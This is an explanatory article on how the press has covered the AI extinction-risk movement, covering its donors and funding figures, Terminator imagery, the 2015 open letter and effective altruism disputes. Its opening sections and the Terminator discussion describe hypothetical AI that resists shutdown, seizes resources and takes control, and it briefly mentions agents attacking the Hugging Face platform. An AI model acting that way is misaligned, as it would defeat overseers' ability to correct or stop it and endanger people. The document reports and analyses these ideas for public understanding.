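# How the press has covered the AI extinction-risk movement: science fiction, billionaire donors and rival causes

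## The movement, its donors and the three frames

The AI extinction-risk movement is a loose network of researchers, campaigners and funders who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or most people, and that governments and companies should act now to prevent this. It took shape in the 2000s on internet forums and in a few university departments, and for years hardly anyone outside technology and academic philosophy had heard of it. By autumn 2026 it was prominent enough for the White House to campaign against effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplies many of its members and much of its money. Journalists have tended to explain it in one of three ways: as a fear borrowed from science fiction, as the project of a few very rich donors, or as a distraction from more urgent causes.

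### The argument and the people who make it

The argument for extinction risk begins with the several companies trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. Engineers train such systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably check which goals a trained system has. Those goals may differ from the ones its makers intended, and specialists call such a system "misaligned". A misaligned system would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal, and if it were more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to stop it. Humanity could then lose control of its future or die out, even if the system bore no one ill will. People who accept this reasoning disagree widely about how likely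 this outcome is and how soon it might come.

The worry is older than the movement. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, notes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might replace their makers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has pressed the point since the 2000s, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) explainer that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran in October 2026. An online community, the rationalists, grew up around his writing. They try to reason about everything using evidence and probability, and they took up AI extinction risk early.

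Effective altruism (EA) has a different starting point, Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to found GiveWell, which evaluates how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. EA's three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. EA turned to AI partly because of longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations is a key moral priority. Singer recounts that some members argued that the loss of all future generations would far outweigh any near-term concern. But people who aren't longtermists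 may also fear AI if they expect dangerous systems within a decade, because those systems would threaten people alive today.

Rationalists and effective altruists share many members and ideas, but neither group is the same as the extinction-risk movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", in an article Khaleej Times published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In the same article, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in New York recalled that he had found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" before he changed his mind. The term AI safety is broader and covers any work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people who do this work have no settled opinion on extinction. Newspapers, however, often use the term for the extinction-risk movement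 alone.

Beyond these two communities, the movement includes academic institutes, independent research groups, campaign organisations and staff at the AI companies. People move between them, some through a training programme called MATS. According to the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) by Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, a few students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started the programme as a side project, a summer course for software engineers. The funder gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, including at government institutes and the largest AI companies.

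People worried about extinction have long disagreed about whether to work at those companies. Supporters argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, so people who take the danger seriously had better be among the builders, with access to the newest models. Effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic on roughly this reasoning, according to *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist syndicated in Hindustan Times. The leader adds that they have probably accelerated AI by creating more laboratories and so more competition. Opponents inside the movement say much the same, and campaign groups such as PauseAI want companies to stop training more powerful systems. The largest funder takes a position between the two sides. Berger reports that some candidates for grantmaking jobs think safety work at a big AI company, where they could earn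 millions of dollars a year, would be comparably useful. But his colleagues tell laboratory staff that many of them could achieve more by founding projects of their own. Because of these disagreements, it matters whom a reporter means by "the doomers", a mostly hostile term for people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe.

### The money

Press accounts of the movement's finances focus on a few donors. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as funders of research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, adds Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's most visible donors until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Elon Musk, an early supporter, spoke for years of AI as a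 threat to humanity, gave money to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the issue, and helped create OpenAI in 2015 as a safeguard.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are by far the largest of these donors. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion, most of it from the couple's fortune. Forbes India's *Change agents* lists $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago. It also lists money that went to AI companies, including $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 and a personal investment by Moskovitz in Anthropic's $124 million funding round of 2021. The couple hold no stake in OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved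 their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million by that November, into a non-profit vehicle, which Tuna said was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

Tallinn gives on a smaller scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put his grant round that year at $34.92 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted a slightly lower total of $34.33 million, with about $29 million going to AI.

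The best guide to the current size of AI giving is the largest funder's own accounts. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The funder expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August alone. These sums cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people.

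The same donors also pay for malaria nets and vaccination campaigns, largely on GiveWell's advice. Coefficient Giving began as a project inside GiveWell. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in the coming year, and in July it raised that to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced a further increase in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, bringing the total to $4.5 billion over three years. These are promises, and the grants follow more slowly. GiveWell's yearly totals, which include money from other donors, appear in its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) and its earlier announcement.

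| | AI safety | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m from Coefficient Giving | $397m through GiveWell, all donors |
| 2025 | $351m from Coefficient Giving | $418m through GiveWell, all donors |
| 2026 | over $1bn expected from Coefficient Giving | $1bn promised by Coefficient Giving to GiveWell's recommendations; about $373m granted by 30 November, per Reid |
| Largest single grant | $160m from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a new research organisation | $276m for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, $212m of it from Coefficient Giving |

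Robinson told AFP that global health has for many years received "much more money than AI". That is right over the whole period, since Forbes India reports that the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health. It is also right for philanthropy at large. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the Gates Foundation alone grants about 8.5 times as much each year as Coefficient Giving. The picture is less clear for Coefficient Giving itself in recent years. GiveWell described the original $175 million as roughly in line with past support, and that is half of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI in 2025, though it also funds global health work outside GiveWell. In 2026 its planned commitments to AI and to GiveWell's recommendations are about equal.

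Both sums may soon look small. Smith reports one estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets if they sell shares to the public as planned. Smith also reports that Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient Giving as a place to send their money.

### Three frames as claims to test

A frame is the side of a story that a journalist chooses to stress, which affects what the story appears to be about. One example is the $160 million grant to Resolution, which will research how to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human intentions. A reporter could open with the technical problem, the Facebook fortune that funded the grant, or the number of bed nets the same sum would buy. A picture editor could illustrate any of these versions with a red-eyed metal skull. All the versions could be accurate and still give readers quite different ideas of the subject.

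Agenda setting is a separate effect of coverage. The more prominently the press reports an issue, the more important people tend to think it is, whatever their views on it. A mocking article about killer robots may therefore make AI extinction seem more important to readers, even while convincing them that the people who worry about it are cranks.

Reporters seldom state a frame outright, so testing one requires turning it into a claim first. For the science-fiction frame, the claim is that people fear AI extinction because films taught them to. If so, people who have seen more of these films should worry more, and the argument for extinction risk should depend on things that only films supply, such as robot bodies or a machine's hatred of people. The argument set out above depends on neither. Dates only partly help to test the claim. Turing's warning came some three decades before *The Terminator*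 (1984), but Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* put a robot revolt on stage in the early 1920s, so fiction may have shaped even the earliest warnings. The claim could also be true of the public but not of researchers, who may have come to the same fear in another way.

According to the donor-influence frame, the concern exists because rich people pay for it. Donors' own statements are good evidence for a more modest version, that donors made the field as large as it is. Berger told Smith that organisations such as Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". In his annual letter, he credits the funder with having "jumpstarted the field" from 2015. Funders have reason to exaggerate their own role, but the budgets make the claim plausible.

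The bolder claim, that nobody would believe in the danger without the money, is much harder to defend. Yudkowsky was publishing his warnings years before 2015. Berger joined the funder as a sceptic about its AI work and says that the pace of AI progress changed his mind. His account is a single anecdote from an interested party, but it counts against the idea that salaries determine what people believe. A proper test would involve checking whether grantees held their views before they received the grants, and whether people who never took the money share those views.

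The rival-causes frame contains two claims that call for different evidence. The first is that spending on AI safety takes money from the poor. The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times describes longtermists as bound to forestall distant risks "even if that starves today's good causes". Coefficient Giving has raised its budgets for both causes, so neither has shrunk to fund the other, but this does not refute the claim, since each dollar can still go to only one of them. Berger concedes in the Coefficient Giving letter that "we still face some zero-sum budget decisions". The frame also leaves out that Coefficient Giving names rapid AI progress as a secondary reason for spending its global health money sooner, on the theory that a world made rich by safe AI would need less aid later.

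The other claim is that talk of extinction draws the attention of journalists and legislators away from harms that AI does today, such as bias, surveillance and labour abuses, which are the subject of AI ethics. Grant budgets cannot settle this, because testing it requires counts of news coverage and an estimate of what reporters and politicians would otherwise have discussed.

None of these claims depends on whether the danger is real. Asteroids can hit the Earth even though they are also the subject of films. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and the fact that billionaires fund much of the research on it is no evidence against the disease. A real risk can also attract more money than anyone can usefully spend on it. Conversely, showing that the fear owes nothing to Hollywood, that donors followed the researchers, and that no other cause lost money would not show that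 AI is dangerous. The origin of a belief does affect one kind of evidence, though. If money shaped who entered the field and who stayed, then the number of experts in it who call the risk serious is weaker evidence than it seems, and outsiders have to rely more on the experts' arguments.

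## Terminator pictures and celebrity warnings, 2012 to 2022

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a plan for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to examine technologies that might wipe out humanity. The next day the BBC ran the news with a picture of the Terminator. Campaigners complained about that picture for the next decade.

### Cambridge, November 2012

The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre. The University of Cambridge's announcement mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but was mostly about AI. Price and Tallinn stressed how uncertain their projections were and gave this as a reason for doing research. Their reasoning started from the mathematician I. J. Good, a friend of Alan Turing. In 1965 Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a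 machine able to design better machines keeps improving itself until people are left far behind. To show that such a machine could endanger people without hating them, Price pointed to gorillas, which are dying out because people have changed their habitat to suit themselves.

Two months later Price (2013) set out the argument in full in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for The New York Times. He wrote that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, because a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. Engineers face different limits, so they may one day build machines that do what brains do, only much faster and better. People dominate other species because they are better at controlling their surroundings, and a machine that was better still would take that position from them. Price argued that computers could be dangerous even if,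 as some critics object, they will never do philosophy or appreciate the sublime. He described "dumb optimizers", machines with a simple goal such as making furniture, which realize they could make far more of it by seizing resources people need to survive. He also wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn sometimes was.

Little of this reached the top of the news reports. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator, with a caption explaining that in the film the machines turn on the humans. The article reported that the scientists thought it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Price had used that word, but his statement, given at greater length in the Associated Press report *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), doesn't mention robots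 or an uprising. He says there that dismissing the concerns is dangerous because nobody knows how serious the risks are or when they might arise. The BBC did quote Price's remark that the threat would come from "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us", but only in the second-last sentence. Its list of the dangers that the centre would study left out AI.

Price recalled Tallinn saying that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. One headline, printed in quotation marks, turned this into "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", presenting his occasional feeling about his own death as a statistic that applied to readers. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, the Uehiro Centre's post on an Oxford ethics blog, preserves the headline in a collection made at the time.

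Other outlets mixed up several subjects. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* announced an investigation into killer robots overthrowing civilisation, but then quoted the centre's website accurately and at length. It closed with a call by Human Rights Watch for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets in war, though that was a separate campaign. *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, in Maclean's, used that label although one member of the group had spent his career in software. Legge (2012), in The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?*, reported Price's words fairly under a photograph of a Toyota robot playing the violin.

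Some reports were sober. Hui gave the film comparison one sentence, about the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and left room for Price's explanation. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed robots that escape human control first but also covered nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change. The headlines in the Uehiro post were chosen because they were silly, so they show the science-fiction frame at its most extreme. Only systematic counts of coverage could show how common the frame was.

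### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk, 2014

The next film comparison came from scientists, in *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion article that The Independent published on 1 May 2014. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written a leading AI textbook. They began with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, because they feared that it would tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They then discussed autonomous weapons, economic upheaval and AI's longer-term impact, which they thought would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". The headline named only Hawking and the film. The line below it mentioned Russell, the only AI researcher of the four, only as part of "a group of leading scientists".

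Two days later UPI's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) said the physicist had written an article "inspired by the new Johnny Depp flick". The agency named his co-authors and quoted them at some length. But it also said Hawking had called dismissing the AI threat the "worst mistake in history", where the four had written "potentially our worst mistake". The missing "potentially" matters less than UPI's account of the film's role. The scientists had used the film to introduce their subject and warned readers not to be misled by it, but UPI presented it as the source of their concern.

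That July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the first widely read book devoted to the argument. Bostrom holds that an extremely intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that even a trivial one, such as making paperclips, would give it reason to seize resources. In August Elon Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers and told them that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His comparison fit in a headline more easily than Bostrom's argument, which took several chapters. Journalists have often introduced Bostrom as a pessimist since then. Scientific American has called him an "AI doomsayer", and The New Yorker titled its 2015 profile of him *The Doomsday Invention*.

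Some critics engage with the book's argument. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that Bostrom takes the possibility of superintelligence for granted, and that software built to pursue a set goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. The first objection has some force because nobody could show in 2014 that such a system was feasible, though Bostrom does spend a chapter on possible routes to one. The second misses his argument, in which control is only a means to the set goal. Newspaper readers would have struggled to notice this difference, because a picture of an armed robot doesn't show the robot's motives.

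Hawking returned to the subject in December. His often-quoted warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" came in answer to a question about new software that helped him to write and speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported him accurately and included a second opinion from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who thought that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". Yet Carpenter also conceded that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. The BBC put Carpenter's remarks under the subheading "Rise of the robots", although he had been talking about computing power and algorithms.

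Hawking had added nothing to what Good wrote in 1965, or to what he had signed with Russell seven months earlier. His warning drew attention because of his reputation. An academic who responded in The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* wrote that a warning from someone so "high profile, able and credible" deserved a quick reply. But Hawking's credibility came from the physics of black holes, and his fame is little evidence of whether he was right about computers.

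### The open letter of January 2015

In the first days of 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records that the organisers admitted no journalists and let no one share what a participant had said without permission. The organisers wanted candid discussion, but these rules also left reporters with little information beyond the open letter that the institute released on 11 January.

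The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild and never mentions extinction. It opens by describing a "broad consensus" that AI is progressing steadily, with huge potential benefits and some pitfalls to avoid. The closing part, addressed to fields from economics and law to computer security, calls research on making AI robust and beneficial "important and timely". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the early signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them the three co-founders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz and the president of the main professional association for AI. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed, as did Hawking and Musk, both advisers to CSER.

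Three reports of 12 January show how differently editors could present the same text.

| Report | Headline | Picture | How the article described the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) | the same | Roboy, a humanoid research robot from Zurich | Scientists and entrepreneurs urge a renewed focus on safety and ethics |
| Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* | the same, ending "of artificial intelligence" | Hawking, with "out of control computers" from the film *I, Robot* | A document that employees of AI companies have also signed |
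| Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending* (2015) | the same, ending "humanity" | The Terminator | A promise that AI won't end humanity |

The wire report in the first row kept the letter's meaning but ran with a picture of a humanoid robot. Griffin's headline is also accurate, but the film still beside it suggests the opposite. Silicon Republic's headline was wrong, because the signatories had recommended a research programme and had not made a deal or promised anything about the fate of humanity. The headline also left out the benefits, which the letter puts first, and most of the signatories who understood the technology.

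Statt (2015) opened CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* dramatically, writing that a "sociopathic supercomputer" able to enslave mankind was still decades away, but then gave a fair account of who had signed. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) reported that Musk and Hawking had "issued" the letter, although it also reproduced Musk's tweet crediting the letter to the "world's top artificial intelligence developers".

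One technology writer was angry enough to respond with his own open letter, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, which he posted on the discussion site Slashdot as malachiorion (2015). He summarised an analysis he had written for Popular Science after speaking to the institute and to a researcher who had contributed to the original letter, and he accused tech reporters of getting the story wrong on purpose. The headlines show that reporters misread the original letter, but not that they did so deliberately, and they had some excuse. The research agenda that accompanied it discussed the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems, among many nearer problems, and the institute described its mission as reducing existential risks. Reporters who connected the letter with extinction were drawing on what its organisers believed, but they were wrong to attribute that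 belief to everyone who had signed.

Musk gave the press a second story on 15 January, when he pledged $10 million for research grants along the lines the letter proposed, with the institute administering them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded his explanation that "AI safety is important" and that he wanted to keep AI beneficial. The gift strengthened the impression that the whole effort was his. Three years later, The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) explained his fears in one sentence about smarter machines turning against people and a parenthesis naming *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001*.

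### Why newsrooms reached for the films

A picture desk has to illustrate an AI story, but the danger Price described has no distinctive look, since a furniture factory that optimises too hard looks like any other. The university had supplied a photograph of the three founders, but most readers would not have recognised them. Most would have recognised the Terminator and understood, even while scrolling past, that the article was about machines and the end of the world.

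The Uehiro Centre post describes how one such choice leads to the next. Staid old Cambridge worrying about wild future threats makes a good story, and it doesn't matter if readers find it silly as long as they find it interesting. Editors then illustrate it with images from the culture they share with readers, even when researchers have explained that the real threat is different. Outlets copy each other, adding some distortion each time, and journalists who come to the subject later get their idea of it from the earlier pictures.

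The Cambridge story supports the claim about copying. Waibel's *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (2012) relayed the BBC's report to readers of Robohub, a robotics site, with another picture of a Terminator. A day later, Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) repeated a phrase from the Daily Mail for readers in India. Neither article shows any sign of new contact with the founders.

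Readers have their own reason to think of films. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, written in 2023 when the same comparisons had returned with the chatbots, the political scientist Daniel Drezner points to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. History offers hardly any examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so people, including experts, fall back on fiction. *Not Built to Think About AI*, an earlier text from inside the movement, makes a point that sceptics of the movement tend to overlook: films may also make people too calm, because their heroes nearly always find a way to win at the last minute.

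The movement's own publicity encouraged the comparison with science fiction. In its announcement, Cambridge mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and Price spoke of a "Pandora's box" moment. Price expected the comparison. He told the university's press office that ideas like these can seem "the stuff of science fiction", and that leaving them outside serious research for that reason would be an additional danger.

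Defence officials used the film for a different purpose. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the question of what to do about weapons that could kill without a human decision. Reynolds (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found the same reference in remarks by Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who asked how America should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Work's worry was that another country would have such weapons first, which is a reason to build them faster. Extinction-risk campaigners mostly want the opposite, so by the later 2010s readers could find the Terminator in arguments both for speeding AI up and for slowing it down.

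### Overpopulation on Mars

Some AI researchers thought the warnings were premature. The best-known reply came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The people he was answering had also rejected Hollywood's idea that the danger was evil AI. His point about timing is more serious. Until someone has built a machine similar to the dangerous one, researchers can't tell which precautions would help, and in the meantime they could be working on existing problems.

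The four scientists in The Independent had already tried to answer this point. They wrote that if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would reply "OK, call us when you get here". Russell later suggested in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better analogy than Ng's would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Both replies assume that superhuman AI is on its way. In 2015 many of Ng's colleagues doubted that, and disagreement about timing explains more of this dispute than disagreement about robots does.

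The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological change, ridiculed the warnings. It gives a yearly Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines, and the 2015 award went to the "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. The label fits them badly, since Musk's car company was developing automated driving, Hawking depended on a computer to speak, and many of the open letter's signatories built AI for a living. Both the award and the earlier headline about technophobes ignored the possibility that a person can want a technology and still think it dangerous.

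### The quarrel over the comparison

Most people who spoke for the movement did not want the film associated with their work. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. She objected that the film makes people imagine a scheming machine, when real AI systems have "no malevolence". Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that everyone on every side was annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on each article. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on another podcast that films about robots that deeply hate humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of such films find the idea ridiculous.

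In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, skluug, objected to these disclaimers in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Skluug argued that rogue AI is both a good plot and a real concern because people might build AI more powerful than themselves, and it might not share their goals. Skluug considered campaigners who deny the resemblance short-sighted and less than honest, if only with themselves. In skluug's view, a listener who hears that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hears about machines that wipe out humanity, will suspect a misunderstanding or a trick. Skluug also noted that two asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, are supposed to have helped win political support for tracking asteroids. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because astronomers had recently watched a comet strike Jupiter when the films came out, and AI had produced no comparable spectacle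 by 2022.

The essay is strongest on the film itself. In the first two *Terminator* films, the US military hands control of its weapons to a computer network called Skynet. Skynet learns quickly, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it attacks them to prevent this. The case for extinction risk has a counterpart to each of these events, including the machine's resistance to being switched off. A character in the first film explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", so it acts to preserve itself. The hatred of humanity that the movement's communicators object to most often is part of the film's reputation, not its plot. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, whose villain likens people to a plague.

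The film differs from Price's argument in other real ways. Skynet turns on people when it becomes self-aware, while Price's furniture factory is dangerous without being aware of anything. This matters to anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious, because the film suggests that a machine without consciousness would not be dangerous. Skynet also sets out to kill everyone. In Price's gorilla example, people harmed the gorillas while pursuing something else, and a machine with no view of humanity could do the same damage. Nobody on either side treats the film's time travel as part of the argument.

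The humanoid robots are more misleading than the time travel, because they suggest that people are safe until someone builds a good mechanical body. *Not Built to Think About AI* points out that a clever system would have easier ways to kill, such as engineering a virus, and would be unlikely to leave survivors to organise a resistance. It also quotes a 2011 exchange on American public radio, in which a reporter asked what could be worse than the film's ruined landscape with people hiding from lasers. Keefe Roedersheimer, a programmer, replied, "All the people are dead." A film with that plot would be over in minutes, and studios need a war that either side might win.

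Not everyone in the movement expects a sudden attack by a single machine. The researcher Paul Christiano has described scenarios in which people come to rely on many AI systems and gradually lose control of them. The news site Vox wrote in its headline about his ideas that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, and it misread the "influence" that such systems might seek as persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that one of his two scenarios "really is more like Terminator".

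The film's backstory, which takes up a few lines of dialogue, therefore resembles the argument, but nearly everything a photograph can show from the film does not. A writer could explain this difference in a full article and use the film honestly, as the Independent's four authors had used *Transcendence*, but a picture of a metal skull above a headline can't convey it.

None of this settles whether the researchers took their fear from fiction. Grba thinks fiction played a large part. He notes that generations of engineers found ideas in the novels of Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, and he finds Bostrom's work full of science-fiction tropes. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", taught computer science and wrote novels. But researchers also influenced fiction. Good published his paper on the intelligence explosion three years before *2001* reached cinemas,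 and he advised the film's director. When reporters used HAL to explain what worried Price and Tallinn, they were using a character from that film to explain Good's idea.

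## Malaria nets, longtermism and FTX, 2015 to 2022

Until the summer of 2015, journalists who found the extinction-risk movement odd mostly compared it to a film. That August, Dylan Matthews, a reporter at the American news site Vox, argued instead that the fear of AI was taking over effective altruism, a movement he admired for helping the poor.

### A weekend at Google

Matthews had just attended Effective Altruism Global, a three-day conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Vox titled his report *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, and the rest of the headline said that he had left worried. The report opens with an organiser telling the audience that everyone in the room is trying to save the world, a scene that NextBillion (2015) reprinted.

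He was already sympathetic to the movement when he came. In The Washington Post he had described people who took highly paid jobs so they could give money to global health charities, a practice called earning to give. Other coverage was also favorable. That June, The Atlantic's *The Greatest Good* had described the philosopher William MacAskill as the polite young steward of a movement known as "generosity for nerds".

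At Google, Matthews found people talking mostly about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalls that the main panel included Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Matthews left afraid that clever people who could do enormous good for the poorest were becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that didn't exist. Vox ran the article with a subheading saying that many of them were more excited about fighting "malevolent" AI than about helping the poor, which evoked the film villain that researchers kept disowning. One reader, Hasnain (2015), shared the article and asked whether people who argued for AI research while others were suffering in poverty knew how insensitive they sounded.

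The programme was more mixed than the subheading suggested. Jeff Kaufman gave a talk on why effective altruists should put global poverty first and posted it as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). When the conference moved on to Oxford at the end of August, MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) remarked that it was strange for an institute for theoretical computer science to share an event with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in East Africa. This doesn't refute Matthews, who was complaining about proportion and manners. Several effective altruists conceded in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement needed to take his criticisms seriously, but insisted that the long-run benefits of reducing poverty were "hardly a 'rounding error'".

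Matthews also offered an explanation for the drift, summarised in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). He argued that a movement full of white, male technology workers had come to favour ideas that reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members", and that computer scientists had convinced each other that computer science would save the world. Robert Wiblin disputed the history in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015). He wrote that the early worriers were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked across disciplines, and that he had been studying genetics and economics himself. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), complained that the movement couldn't win, since critics called its philosophers unqualified and its computer scientists self-interested. Wiblin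 and Carey were insiders writing from memory, so their account of who came first is weak evidence. But a narrow membership would not show that a cause is mistaken, and Matthews's own favourite cause, farm animal welfare, appealed to much the same people.

The conference had let journalists quote anything they heard. Matthews says the organisers dropped that rule for later events because of his article.

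### Bostrom's sum

The part of the article that lasted was about the arithmetic effective altruists use to compare options. They calculate each option's expected value by multiplying how good an outcome would be by the chance of bringing it about. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people therefore counts the same as saving 100 people for certain.

Matthews took his example from Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom estimates that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life, a one followed by 54 zeros, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers. At 100 years each, that makes 10⁵² lives. He allows this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Then he imagines lowering the risk of extinction by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". A billionth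 is 10⁻⁹ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction comes to 10⁻²⁰, and the whole sum is:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom himself values the reduction in risk at only 10²⁰ lives, or a hundred billion times a billion. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the multiplication and got 10³⁰, which another reader confirmed. Going by the printed figures, Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion. Matthews quoted the sentence without noticing the error, then changed "a hundred billion times" as many lives to "100 billion more". Neither slip affects the conclusion, which is a reason to be wary of the method, since few other arguments about charity could still hold after an error that large.

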